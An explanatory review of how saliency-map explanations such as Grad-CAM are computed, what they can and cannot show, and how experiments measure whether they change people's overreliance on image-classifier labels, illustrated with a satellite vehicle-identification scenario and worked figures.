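# Saliency Maps and Analyst Overreliance on Image Classifiers

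## Image classifiers, heatmaps and how overreliance is measured

An imagery analyst opens a satellite photograph of a vehicle park. A computer program has already drawn a box around one of the vehicles and labelled it "tank, 91%". A coloured overlay on the vehicle is red over the front of the hull and fades to blue at the edges. The label may be wrong (the vehicle could be a truck under a tarpaulin, for example), and the analyst must accept or reject it.

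An image classifier assigns a label to an image, or to part of one, usually with a confidence score. A heatmap, or saliency map, is an overlay that marks the parts of the image that most influenced the classifier's output, as estimated by one of several methods. Here, "explanation" means anything that appears with an output to account for it, such as a heatmap, similar example images, a written reason, or statistics about the model. Developers add explanations in the hope that analysts will notice when the classifier is wrong. For example, a heatmap that highlights the tree line but not the vehicle should make an analyst suspicious.

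Experiments have had mixed results on whether people become suspicious when they should. Müller (2024) collected 68 user studies of heatmaps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Of the 47 that included a comparison without any explanation, 55% reported that heatmaps improved human performance, 30% that they worsened it and 70% that they had no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report different results for different conditions. Müller warns against relying on them, since they record only that an effect appeared somewhere in a study, not how large it was. The results differ partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers have defined success differently.

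### Overreliance, automation bias and trust

Overreliance means accepting an incorrect machine output. An analyst who confirms a classifier's label of "tank" for a truck has overrelied, regardless of how the analyst felt about the classifier. Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting a correct output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called the two failures misuse and disuse of automation.

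Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of examining the evidence oneself, is one possible cause of overreliance. Overreliance can also occur without it. For example, an analyst can study a blurred vehicle carefully, find nothing that contradicts the classifier's label, and accept the label when it is wrong.

Trust is an attitude, and it is only one of the things that make people more inclined to rely on a machine. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a shortage of time and a heavy workload do so too. An analyst with two hundred boxes to check before a briefing may accept labels from a program they do not trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on human reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) also note that people may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Trust questionnaires therefore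 cannot measure how many wrong outputs people accept.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations of an AI system's answers made people more confident but no more accurate. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a heatmap or a written explanation, and could revise their answer at each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the heatmap or written explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the heatmap or written explanation.

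In a second experiment by the same team, participants who saw the AI's probabilities for every possible answer gave the highest trust ratings (4.54 out of 5). They also recovered from the most AI errors, rejecting the wrong answer and finding the right one 37.5% of the time. Participants who read a written explanation gave a trust rating of 3.95 and recovered from 16.2% of errors. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the figures are weak evidence about which format is better, but they still give some reason not to treat high trust as a sign of overreliance.

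### Judging the image and judging the machine

The analyst in the vehicle park has an image-focused task, deciding what the photograph shows. An engineer who tests the same classifier before delivery has an AI-focused task, judging or predicting what the classifier does, such as whether it recognises tanks by their shape or by the tracks they leave in the mud. Of the studies Müller reviewed, 54% had an AI-focused task, 40% had an image-focused task, and the rest combined the two.

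Heatmaps helped less often in image-focused tasks than in AI-focused ones. In AI-focused tasks they helped mostly when the classifier was wrong, whereas in image-focused tasks they helped only when it was right. Müller attributes this difference to what each person needs to know. A heatmap directly shows the engineer whether the classifier attended to something it should have ignored, but the analyst needs to identify the object, and a heatmap gives only a location.

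The most consistent evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from engineers' work of this kind. In two of the studies, participants who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale, though they did not reject it outright. The benefit varies even within AI-focused work. In one set of experiments, where all participants had to predict the classifier's output, heatmaps helped when the classifier relied on a bias and when it correctly separated two similar kinds of leaf, but not when it kept confusing two species of fox.

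A good result with engineers is therefore weak evidence about analysts. The pattern in image-focused studies is discouraging for a feature meant to catch errors, because the feature helps mainly when the label is already correct. There is also little evidence on people who classify images for a living, since fewer than one in ten of Müller's studies tested experts in the field the images came from.

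### Four outcomes of one decision

A person can accept or reject a label, and the label can be correct or wrong. That gives four outcomes.

| | Label is correct | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | Appropriate acceptance | Overreliance |
| Person rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Two rates summarise the table. The correct-acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs that a person accepts, and the wrong-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs they accept. Many experiments have instead reported how often people agree with the machine overall, which mixes the two rates.

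Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 800 right, and analysts without a heatmap accept 80% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones. Heatmaps A and B are two hypothetical designs.

| Invented figures | No heatmap | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 80% | 88% | 93% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 40% | 54% | 34% |
| All labels accepted | 72% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
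| Decisions that are right | 76% | 79.6% | 87.6% |

Both heatmaps raise total acceptance from 72% to 81.2%. With heatmap B, analysts accept more correct labels and fewer wrong ones, as the designers intended, while with heatmap A they accept more of both. A researcher who recorded only total acceptance could not distinguish the two heatmaps or tell whether overreliance had gone up or down.

Average accuracy is a better guide but can still mislead. With heatmap A, analysts make 64 more right decisions on correct labels and 28 fewer on wrong ones. Because correct labels outnumber wrong ones four to one, the share of right decisions rises from 76% to 79.6%. But the analysts also accept more false labels, 108 rather than 80, and stopping those labels is the main reason for having an analyst in the loop. Heatmap A would still look like a success in an experiment that reported only accuracy. If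 a large enough share of the labels were wrong, the same behaviour would lower accuracy.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that how often people accept a system's outputs only loosely determines their accuracy. If a system is right two times in three and people accept two thirds of its outputs, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which outputs they accept. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that they had selected for measuring reliance carefully. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance.

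### Telling right from wrong, and being willing to accept

Heatmap A changed the analysts' behaviour but did not make them better at spotting errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, quantifies that distinction.

The theory assumes that each label leaves the analyst with an impression of how believable it is. Correct labels seem more believable on average, but the impressions vary, so the bell curve for correct labels overlaps the bell curve for wrong ones. The analyst sets a threshold and accepts every label that seems more believable than that. Two quantities describe the result. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and it measures how well the analyst tells correct labels from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold,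 and it measures how willing the analyst is to accept anything at all. If H is the correct-acceptance rate and F the wrong-acceptance rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use these formulas for AI advice, with one restriction: they count only the cases in which the person's own first answer differed from the machine's.

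For the invented analysts without a heatmap, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.29. With heatmap A, z(0.88) is 1.17 and z(0.54) is 0.10, so d′ is 1.07 and c is −0.64. Heatmap A barely changes the analysts' ability to tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, but it makes them much more willing to accept its answers. Heatmap B raises d′ to 1.89.

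Recent experiments with written explanations rather than heatmaps have found shifts that resemble heatmap A. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, and overall performance improved by two to four percentage points. The effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between correct and wrong advice, so the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell them apart. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports less favourable results. People followed the AI's predictions more often when given explanations, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and accuracy barely changed.

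Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured the threshold directly. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Compared with people who had no help, people needed less evidence to declare the theme present if they received a recommendation (c was 0.19 lower) or a recommendation with an explanation (c was 0.34 lower). Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. The threshold in this experiment describes readiness to see a theme, which is similar but not identical to readiness to accept the AI's recommendation, and word puzzles are very different from photographs.

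Berger and colleagues show that when the machine is more accurate than the person, a lower threshold for accepting its advice improves results even if the person discriminates poorly. In their ten datasets, people accepted too little advice. When the AI contradicted their initial answer, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4. The team found no clear overall pattern in either d′ or c across 16 conditions in which the AI came with an explanation. How lenient a threshold should be depends on the consequences of each kind of error, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes.

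*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection to the usual definition of overreliance, which is that it can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same experiment. Suppose that people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They would have scored higher by following the AI every time, which looks like underreliance. Yet if most of their errors came from accepting wrong recommendations, the usual definition classifies them as overreliant. Guo and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. They add that an explanation gives a perfectly rational person no information they couldn't already get from the image and the AI's output, so any benefit has to come from helping real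 people use that information.

The objection is reasonable, because accepting a label with a 95% chance of being right is sensible even if the label turns out to be wrong. But the head of an analysis cell still needs to know how many false labels analysts accept. The wrong-acceptance rate measures this, provided it is reported with the correct-acceptance rate.

### What a sound experiment needs

To measure a heatmap's effect, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees the classifier's output without the heatmap. Twenty-one of the 68 studies in Müller's review had no comparison without an explanation. Comparing heatmap users with people who work unaided mixes the effect of the heatmap with the effect of the label. In the second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, unaided participants solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with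 no significant differences among them. One of these groups saw only the AI's answer, and another also saw a heatmap. A comparison with only the unaided group would have suggested that the heatmap more than doubled accuracy, although adding it to the AI's answer made no detectable difference.

The experiment also needs enough wrong outputs. If a classifier is right 95% of the time and each participant sees 20 images, each participant sees one error, so a participant's wrong-acceptance rate can only be 0% or 100%. The formula for d′ gives infinity at either value. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which is to add one half to the count of accepted items and one to the total, and then estimate sensitivity over several sets of items. Many experimenters instead choose images on which the classifier does badly; Cohen and colleagues made it wrong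 on four puzzles in ten. This makes the estimates more reliable but the experiment less realistic, since people may behave differently with a tool that errs once in fifty images.

Agreement is not always reliance, either. An analyst who would have called the vehicle a tank anyway has not relied on the classifier by accepting "tank", and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first answer already matches the machine's. Researchers have largely settled on a two-step procedure in which participants answer alone, see the output and can then revise their answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used it. The procedure allows stricter measures, such as the one in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which takes the cases where the person first disagreed with the AI and defines overreliance as the share of wrong outputs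 to which the person then switched. But answering first also changes the situation under study, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it, whereas the analyst in the vehicle park saw the label and the photograph together.

Finally, measuring overreliance requires knowing which labels are correct. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, showed how much the result depends on those labels. They asked 51 Hungarian secondary-school students without medical training to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once unaided and once with a classifier, 28 days apart. In the assisted session, the students first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the classifier's prediction, a confidence score and a heatmap, and then gave a final answer. According to the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays, the classifier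 was wrong on 15 of the 50. By those labels, 15.6% of all assisted decisions were cases of overreliance.

A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same X-rays without seeing the original labels. They placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased, and judged five knees originally labeled healthy to be diseased. When the researchers dropped the doubtful images and rescored the students' original decisions on the other 27 against the panel's grades, measured overreliance fell to 7.8%.

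Dropping the 23 doubtful images, while keeping the original labels, lowered the figure from 15.6% to 11.4%. Relabelling the five knees then lowered it to 7.8%. The classifier had predicted disease on three of the five, so 101 acceptances that had counted as overreliance became appropriate. It had predicted a healthy knee on the other two, so 51 acceptances that had counted as appropriate became overreliance.

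These percentages are shares of all decisions, so they look lower than the wrong-acceptance rates that other experiments report. The three figures correspond to students accepting about 52%, 44% and 35% of the classifier's wrong outputs.

How researchers treat the doubtful images matters as much as the labels. When they kept all 50 images and counted the doubtful knees as healthy, they found 354 cases of overreliance in 2,550 decisions (14%), mostly cases where participants accepted the classifier's false finding of disease. When they counted the doubtful knees as diseased, they found 533 cases (21%), and in all of them participants accepted the classifier's failure to detect disease. The classifier's apparent benefit also changed. Under the public labels, it clearly raised accuracy, from 60.4% to 65.3%. On the 27 images with the panel's grades, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was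 not statistically significant in the main analysis.

The panel's grades may also be wrong. Its three members agreed only slightly better than chance on the exact grade before they discussed the cases, and they may simply have been stricter than the people who labelled the collection. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that conclusions about reliance changed when one expert standard replaced another. Satellite images pose the same problem when nobody has confirmed on the ground what a vehicle was. Every student who saw the classifier's prediction also saw a heatmap, so none of these figures isolates the heatmap's effect.

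## How a heatmap is computed and what it cannot show

Most user studies of heatmaps have used Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues presented in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on a trained classifier without retraining and needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. Each layer of such a network slides small filters over the output of the layer before it. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later filters respond to larger patterns such as a wheel or a turret. Later grids are also coarser. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells in the older VGG-16 network and 7 by 7 in the widely used ResNet-50. The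 rest of the network converts these maps into one score per class.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last feature maps as the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of a class score y, say the score for "tank", with respect to every cell of every feature map. The gradient is the rate at which the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. Grad-CAM then averages the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map Aₖ, which gives the map a single weight:

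αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Next it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative sums with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because they probably belong to other classes in the image. When they kept them, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class. Software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the image, blending smoothly between the centres of neighbouring cells, and usually rescales the values from 0 to 1 before colouring them.

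ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps in its last layer, but two invented maps with four cells each are enough for a calculation by hand.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient for map 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gradient for map 2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The weights are the average gradients, 0.5 for map 1 and −0.3 for map 2. The top-left cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 0 = 2.0. The top-right cell gets −0.9, which becomes zero, the bottom-left cell gets 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the bottom-right cell gets zero. Dividing by the largest value gives 1, 0, 0.35 and 0. A pixel halfway between the centres of the two left-hand cells gets about 0.68 from the blending, although Grad-CAM computed no value for that spot.

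Averaging can hide a cell's own gradients, as it does in the bottom-left cell. Both gradients there are negative, so more of either pattern in that cell would lower the score for "tank", yet the heatmap colours it as evidence for a tank. HiResCAM, a later method, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average. It gives the bottom-left cell −0.9, which becomes zero, and colours only the top-left cell.

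*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on brain scans with small tumours. Grad-CAM typically put 1.65 times as much of its colour on the tumour as a uniform map would have, and HiResCAM put 2.02 times as much. The two methods produce the same map on the last layer of networks such as ResNet, because the gradient there is the same in every cell of a feature map.

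Averaging can also cause problems when an image contains several objects of the same class, which is common in overhead images. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM located only one.

### Integrated gradients and masking

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, which can hide a large influence. Suppose that a score rises in step with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays at 1. For a pixel of brightness 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 if the pixel were black. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate integrated gradients. Their method starts from a baseline image x′, usually all black, fades in the real image x, and adds up the gradients along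 the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here F is the class score, i labels a pixel value, and t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying this by the brightness of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the score. In general, the values for all pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. In practice, the method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

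Integrated gradients assign a value to each pixel, so they avoid Grad-CAM's coarse cells, but these values depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel. Even if a classifier recognised a vehicle by its shadow, the heatmap would show almost no colour in the darkest parts of the shadow. Klotz and colleagues add that a value of zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image.

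Other methods hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes. The best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score based on which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient in that model is its importance value. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the default settings as 50 patches and 1,000 altered copies. LIME needs no access to the network's internals, so a buyer could apply it to a vendor's closed product.

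Extremal perturbation, from *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), searches for the smooth mask of a fixed area, say 5% of the image, that keeps the class score as high as possible while hiding everything else. It repeats the search for different areas and selects the smallest one that keeps the score above a chosen threshold. The result has a more concrete meaning than a colour scale because it shows a part of the image that is enough to produce the label, and the search found no smaller part that is enough.

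Masking also has a weakness, because classifiers can behave unpredictably on images with grey or black holes. When Klotz and colleagues placed a black rectangle over part of a field, the classifier's confidence in "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99, partly because plenty of the field was still visible. The problem should be smaller for a single vehicle, which a mask can cover completely, but what fills the masked area still matters.

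### Cells longer than a tank

In the vehicle park, the overlay was red over the front of the hull and blue at the edges. A Grad-CAM map can support such a detailed reading only if its cells are small enough. A 7 by 7 map over a 224-pixel image has cells 32 pixels wide. At half a metre per pixel, each cell is 16 metres wide, about twice the length of a tank's hull.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue from geometry that a heatmap needs about four cells on a target to locate it reliably. A target that fills a fraction ρ of the image covers about ρ × H × W cells of a map with H by W cells. A tank 8 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers 28 square metres, which is about 0.2% of an image covering 112 by 112 metres.

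| Map | Width of a cell in pixels | Width of a cell on the ground | Cells covered by the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 32 | 16 m | 0.1 |
| 14 × 14 | 16 | 8 m | 0.4 |
| 28 × 28 | 8 | 4 m | 1.8 |
| 56 × 56 | 4 | 2 m | 7 |

On the 7 by 7 map, the tank takes up about a ninth of one cell, so the map cannot separate the turret from the tracks, or the tank from a truck parked beside it. Any gradation of colour across the hull comes from enlarging the map.

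Developers can take the map from an earlier layer with a finer grid, but the patterns in earlier layers are simpler and less specific to a class. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combine a finer layer with the last one. In their tests, this raised the share of maps whose peak fell on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by one point for the largest. The benefit disappeared once targets covered somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, close to their prediction. They tested brain scans and everyday photographs, not satellite images, but the same geometry applies.

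Cropping is another remedy. If the software cuts out a 16-metre square around the vehicle and enlarges it to 224 pixels before classification, each cell covers 2.3 metres and the tank fills about five cells. Enlarging the crop adds no detail, since the tank is still only 16 original pixels long. An analyst therefore needs to know which image the classifier received before interpreting the colours on the tank.

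### The same map for tank and truck

Even a sharp heatmap shows only where in the image the evidence for a class lies. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky, where the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Rudin criticises the practice of showing only the map for the correct class, because a reader who saw both would realise how little either one explains.

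The four-cell example can produce the same result. Suppose the weights for "truck" are 0.05 and −0.025, instead of the 0.5 and −0.3 for "tank". The truck map is then 0.2, 0, 0.075 and 0. Its largest value is a tenth of the tank map's, but after rescaling the truck map becomes 1, 0, 0.38 and 0, and the tank map becomes 1, 0, 0.35 and 0. An analyst could not tell the two overlays apart. Rescaling removes the tenfold difference in strength, so red marks the most influential place in this image for this class, however weak the influence.

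Selvaraju and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as class-discriminative, and their examples support this for images that contain objects of different classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map highlights the cat and the "dog" map highlights the dog. But the analyst usually has one object and two competing labels for it, and the maps for both labels may reasonably highlight the same place.

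Knowing which part of an image a classifier relies on is sometimes enough to find a flaw. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The heatmap was useful because the classifier relied on the wrong part of the image. It would have helped much less if the classifier had relied on the right object but misclassified it.

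### The randomisation tests of 2018

A map can also look sensible while having little to do with the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back layer by layer from the output until none of the original weights remained. They also randomised individual layers on their own. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change substantially in all of these cases.

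Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps differed between a trained network and a random one. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced almost the same crisp outlines from both. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together, also failed the test. That result affects the original evidence for Grad-CAM, because Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM in their experiments with people.

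The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost all resemblance to the original. They compared the outlines to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no classifier. They warned that people cannot judge by eye whether a map reflects the model.

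Later work has disputed how much the tests prove. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure noise scores extremely well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also argued that maps should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random, because if the intact lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either. In their tests, Guided Backprop predicted the effect of hiding parts of an image better than the plain gradient did, despite failing the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backprop passes on modified tasks.

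These objections weaken the tests as a way to rank methods. They are a weaker defense of a map that hardly changes when every weight in the network is random. Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should be sensitive to what the network has learned. Researchers now mostly use the tests as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses them as one diagnostic among several.

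Choosing a similarity measure remains difficult because different measures can give conflicting results. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from before and after randomisation scored 0.963 out of 1 on a common similarity measure, but the most important tenth of their patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce.

### Automatic quality scores

Researchers also grade heatmaps with scores that need no human participants. Faithfulness scores measure whether the highlighted pixels matter to the classifier. In a deletion test, a program removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important, and the class score should fall quickly. In an insertion test, the program adds pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image, and the score should rise quickly. Localisation scores compare the heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the object.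 The simplest, the pointing game, checks whether the heatmap's highest point falls inside the outline. Other scores measure how concentrated a heatmap is, or how much it changes when the image changes slightly, a sensitivity that an opponent can exploit.

Deletion and insertion share the weakness of masking, since a low score may only mean that the classifier was never trained on images with holes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists other choices that affect the result, including the size of the removed pieces and what replaces them. Localisation scores have a different flaw. If a classifier identifies tanks by their tracks in mud, a map that accurately highlights the mud scores worse than one that wrongly highlights the tank.

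The same map can therefore do well on one of the two kinds of score and badly on the other. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated images, one map passed both faithfulness checks but matched the marked regions less well than a random map. Good scores also do not show that a map helps people. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the method with the best scores was not the one that helped participants most.

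### Newer networks and newer methods

Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and exchange information among all of them. A common version uses a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide, so at half a metre per pixel each patch is 8 metres across. Developers have adapted Grad-CAM to these networks, with uneven results. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, it returned a blank map for 7 of 200 images. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that Grad-CAM's sensitivity in randomisation checks was near zero on two vision transformers, and that larger networks did not reliably produce better maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead presents a network designed to make each patch's contribution easier to read. Its maps changed considerably under randomisation.

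The program in the vehicle park draws boxes as well as assigning labels, so it is also a detector. Grad-CAM can explain any output that has a gradient, so a developer can apply it to the score of a single box. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the randomisation tests to detectors.

One recent method tries to supply some of the information heatmaps lack about what the classifier responded to. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026), from AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency, divides an image into nested shapes that are brighter or darker than their surroundings. It labels each shape by size and geometry, for example as a small circle or a large elongated structure, then estimates how much the shape contributes to the class score by averaging the change it makes when added to many different combinations of the other shapes.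 Shapes left out of a combination appear as grey. The output can be a heatmap or a sentence explaining, for example, that a large elongated structure supports the label and a rectangle counts against it.

MorphoSHAP scored better than Grad-CAM on two automatic metrics when tested on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. It averaged 0.885 on insertion, where higher is better, against 0.555 for Grad-CAM, and 0.116 on deletion, where lower is better, against 0.453. These averages cover three networks, including a vision transformer. But EuroSAT's classes are types of land use, so the scores are little evidence of how the method would perform on vehicles. Prabhakaran and colleagues also expect it to work less well when a classifier relies on fine texture. A description such as "large elongated structure" could also fit a tank, a truck or a trailer.

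The user study had 43 participants and used 150 everyday photographs. In one task, participants saw only the parts of a photograph that a method had selected and tried to name the object. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. In the other, they chose the clearest of several maps and picked MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials. Neither task asked them to accept or reject a classifier's label, so the study did not test whether the maps help people catch errors.

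## Experiments with lay participants classifying photographs

Most heatmap experiments have tested people without special training on everyday photographs. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, at least 62% recruited laypeople and 69% used general image collections such as ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of animals and objects. The classifiers were mostly convolutional networks from the mid-2010s. 43% of the studies used a version of ResNet, 21% used VGG and 13% used Inception.

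Müller found no convincing evidence that heatmaps help people name everyday objects or tell similar breeds and species apart. Two studies did report benefits for everyday objects. In one, participants with heatmaps did better than random guessing. In the other, participants recognised objects better from parts of an image selected by a heatmap method than from randomly selected parts. Neither comparison shows that adding a heatmap to the label helps people.

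Training is an exception. In two studies, novices who saw heatmaps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar classes were more accurate on a later test. Müller found that heatmaps in image-focused tasks helped only when the classifier was right. That finding rests on learning experiments like these and one study of doctors, so it is weak evidence about how laypeople accept or reject labels.

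### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay participants to judge whether a classifier had labeled photographs correctly. Of these, 161 judged ImageNet photographs and 159 judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. Participants saw each photograph with the classifier's label and confidence score. The classifier was ResNet-34, a 2015 design that labels 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

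The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups. One group saw only the label and confidence score. Two others also saw a heatmap, made with Grad-CAM for one group and extremal perturbation for the other. A fourth group saw a map from a program that marks the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. The fifth saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. Before every question, all participants also read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three typical photographs of it, so even the first group could compare the image with examples.

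Participants answered five practice questions with feedback and then judged 30 test images, mixed with ten easy ones that served as attention checks. The researchers had digitally altered a third of the test images to fool the classifier. The classifier was right on half of the unaltered images.

For unaltered dog photographs, participants accepted 66.7% of labels with the confidence score alone, 69.1% with Grad-CAM, 73.3% with extremal perturbation and 73.4% with similar photographs. These percentages combine correct and wrong labels. The paper's appendix reports accuracy separately for each, and the share of wrong labels that participants accepted is 100% minus their accuracy on wrong labels.

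| Unaltered photographs | Dogs: correct labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted | Objects: correct labels accepted | Objects: wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 85.6% | 39.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 89.1% | 40.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 79.0% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 39.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 71.2% | 53.8% | 83.8% | 39.6% |
| Similar photographs | 79.6% | 67.0% | 89.3% | 36.7% |

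For dogs, extremal perturbation and similar photographs had much the same effect as the invented heatmap A: people accepted more correct labels and more wrong ones. With the confidence score alone, the group's rates correspond to a d′ of 0.47 and a c of −0.44. With extremal perturbation, d′ is 0.35 and c is −0.63, and the values for similar photographs are almost the same. Participants became more willing to accept labels and, if anything, slightly worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones.

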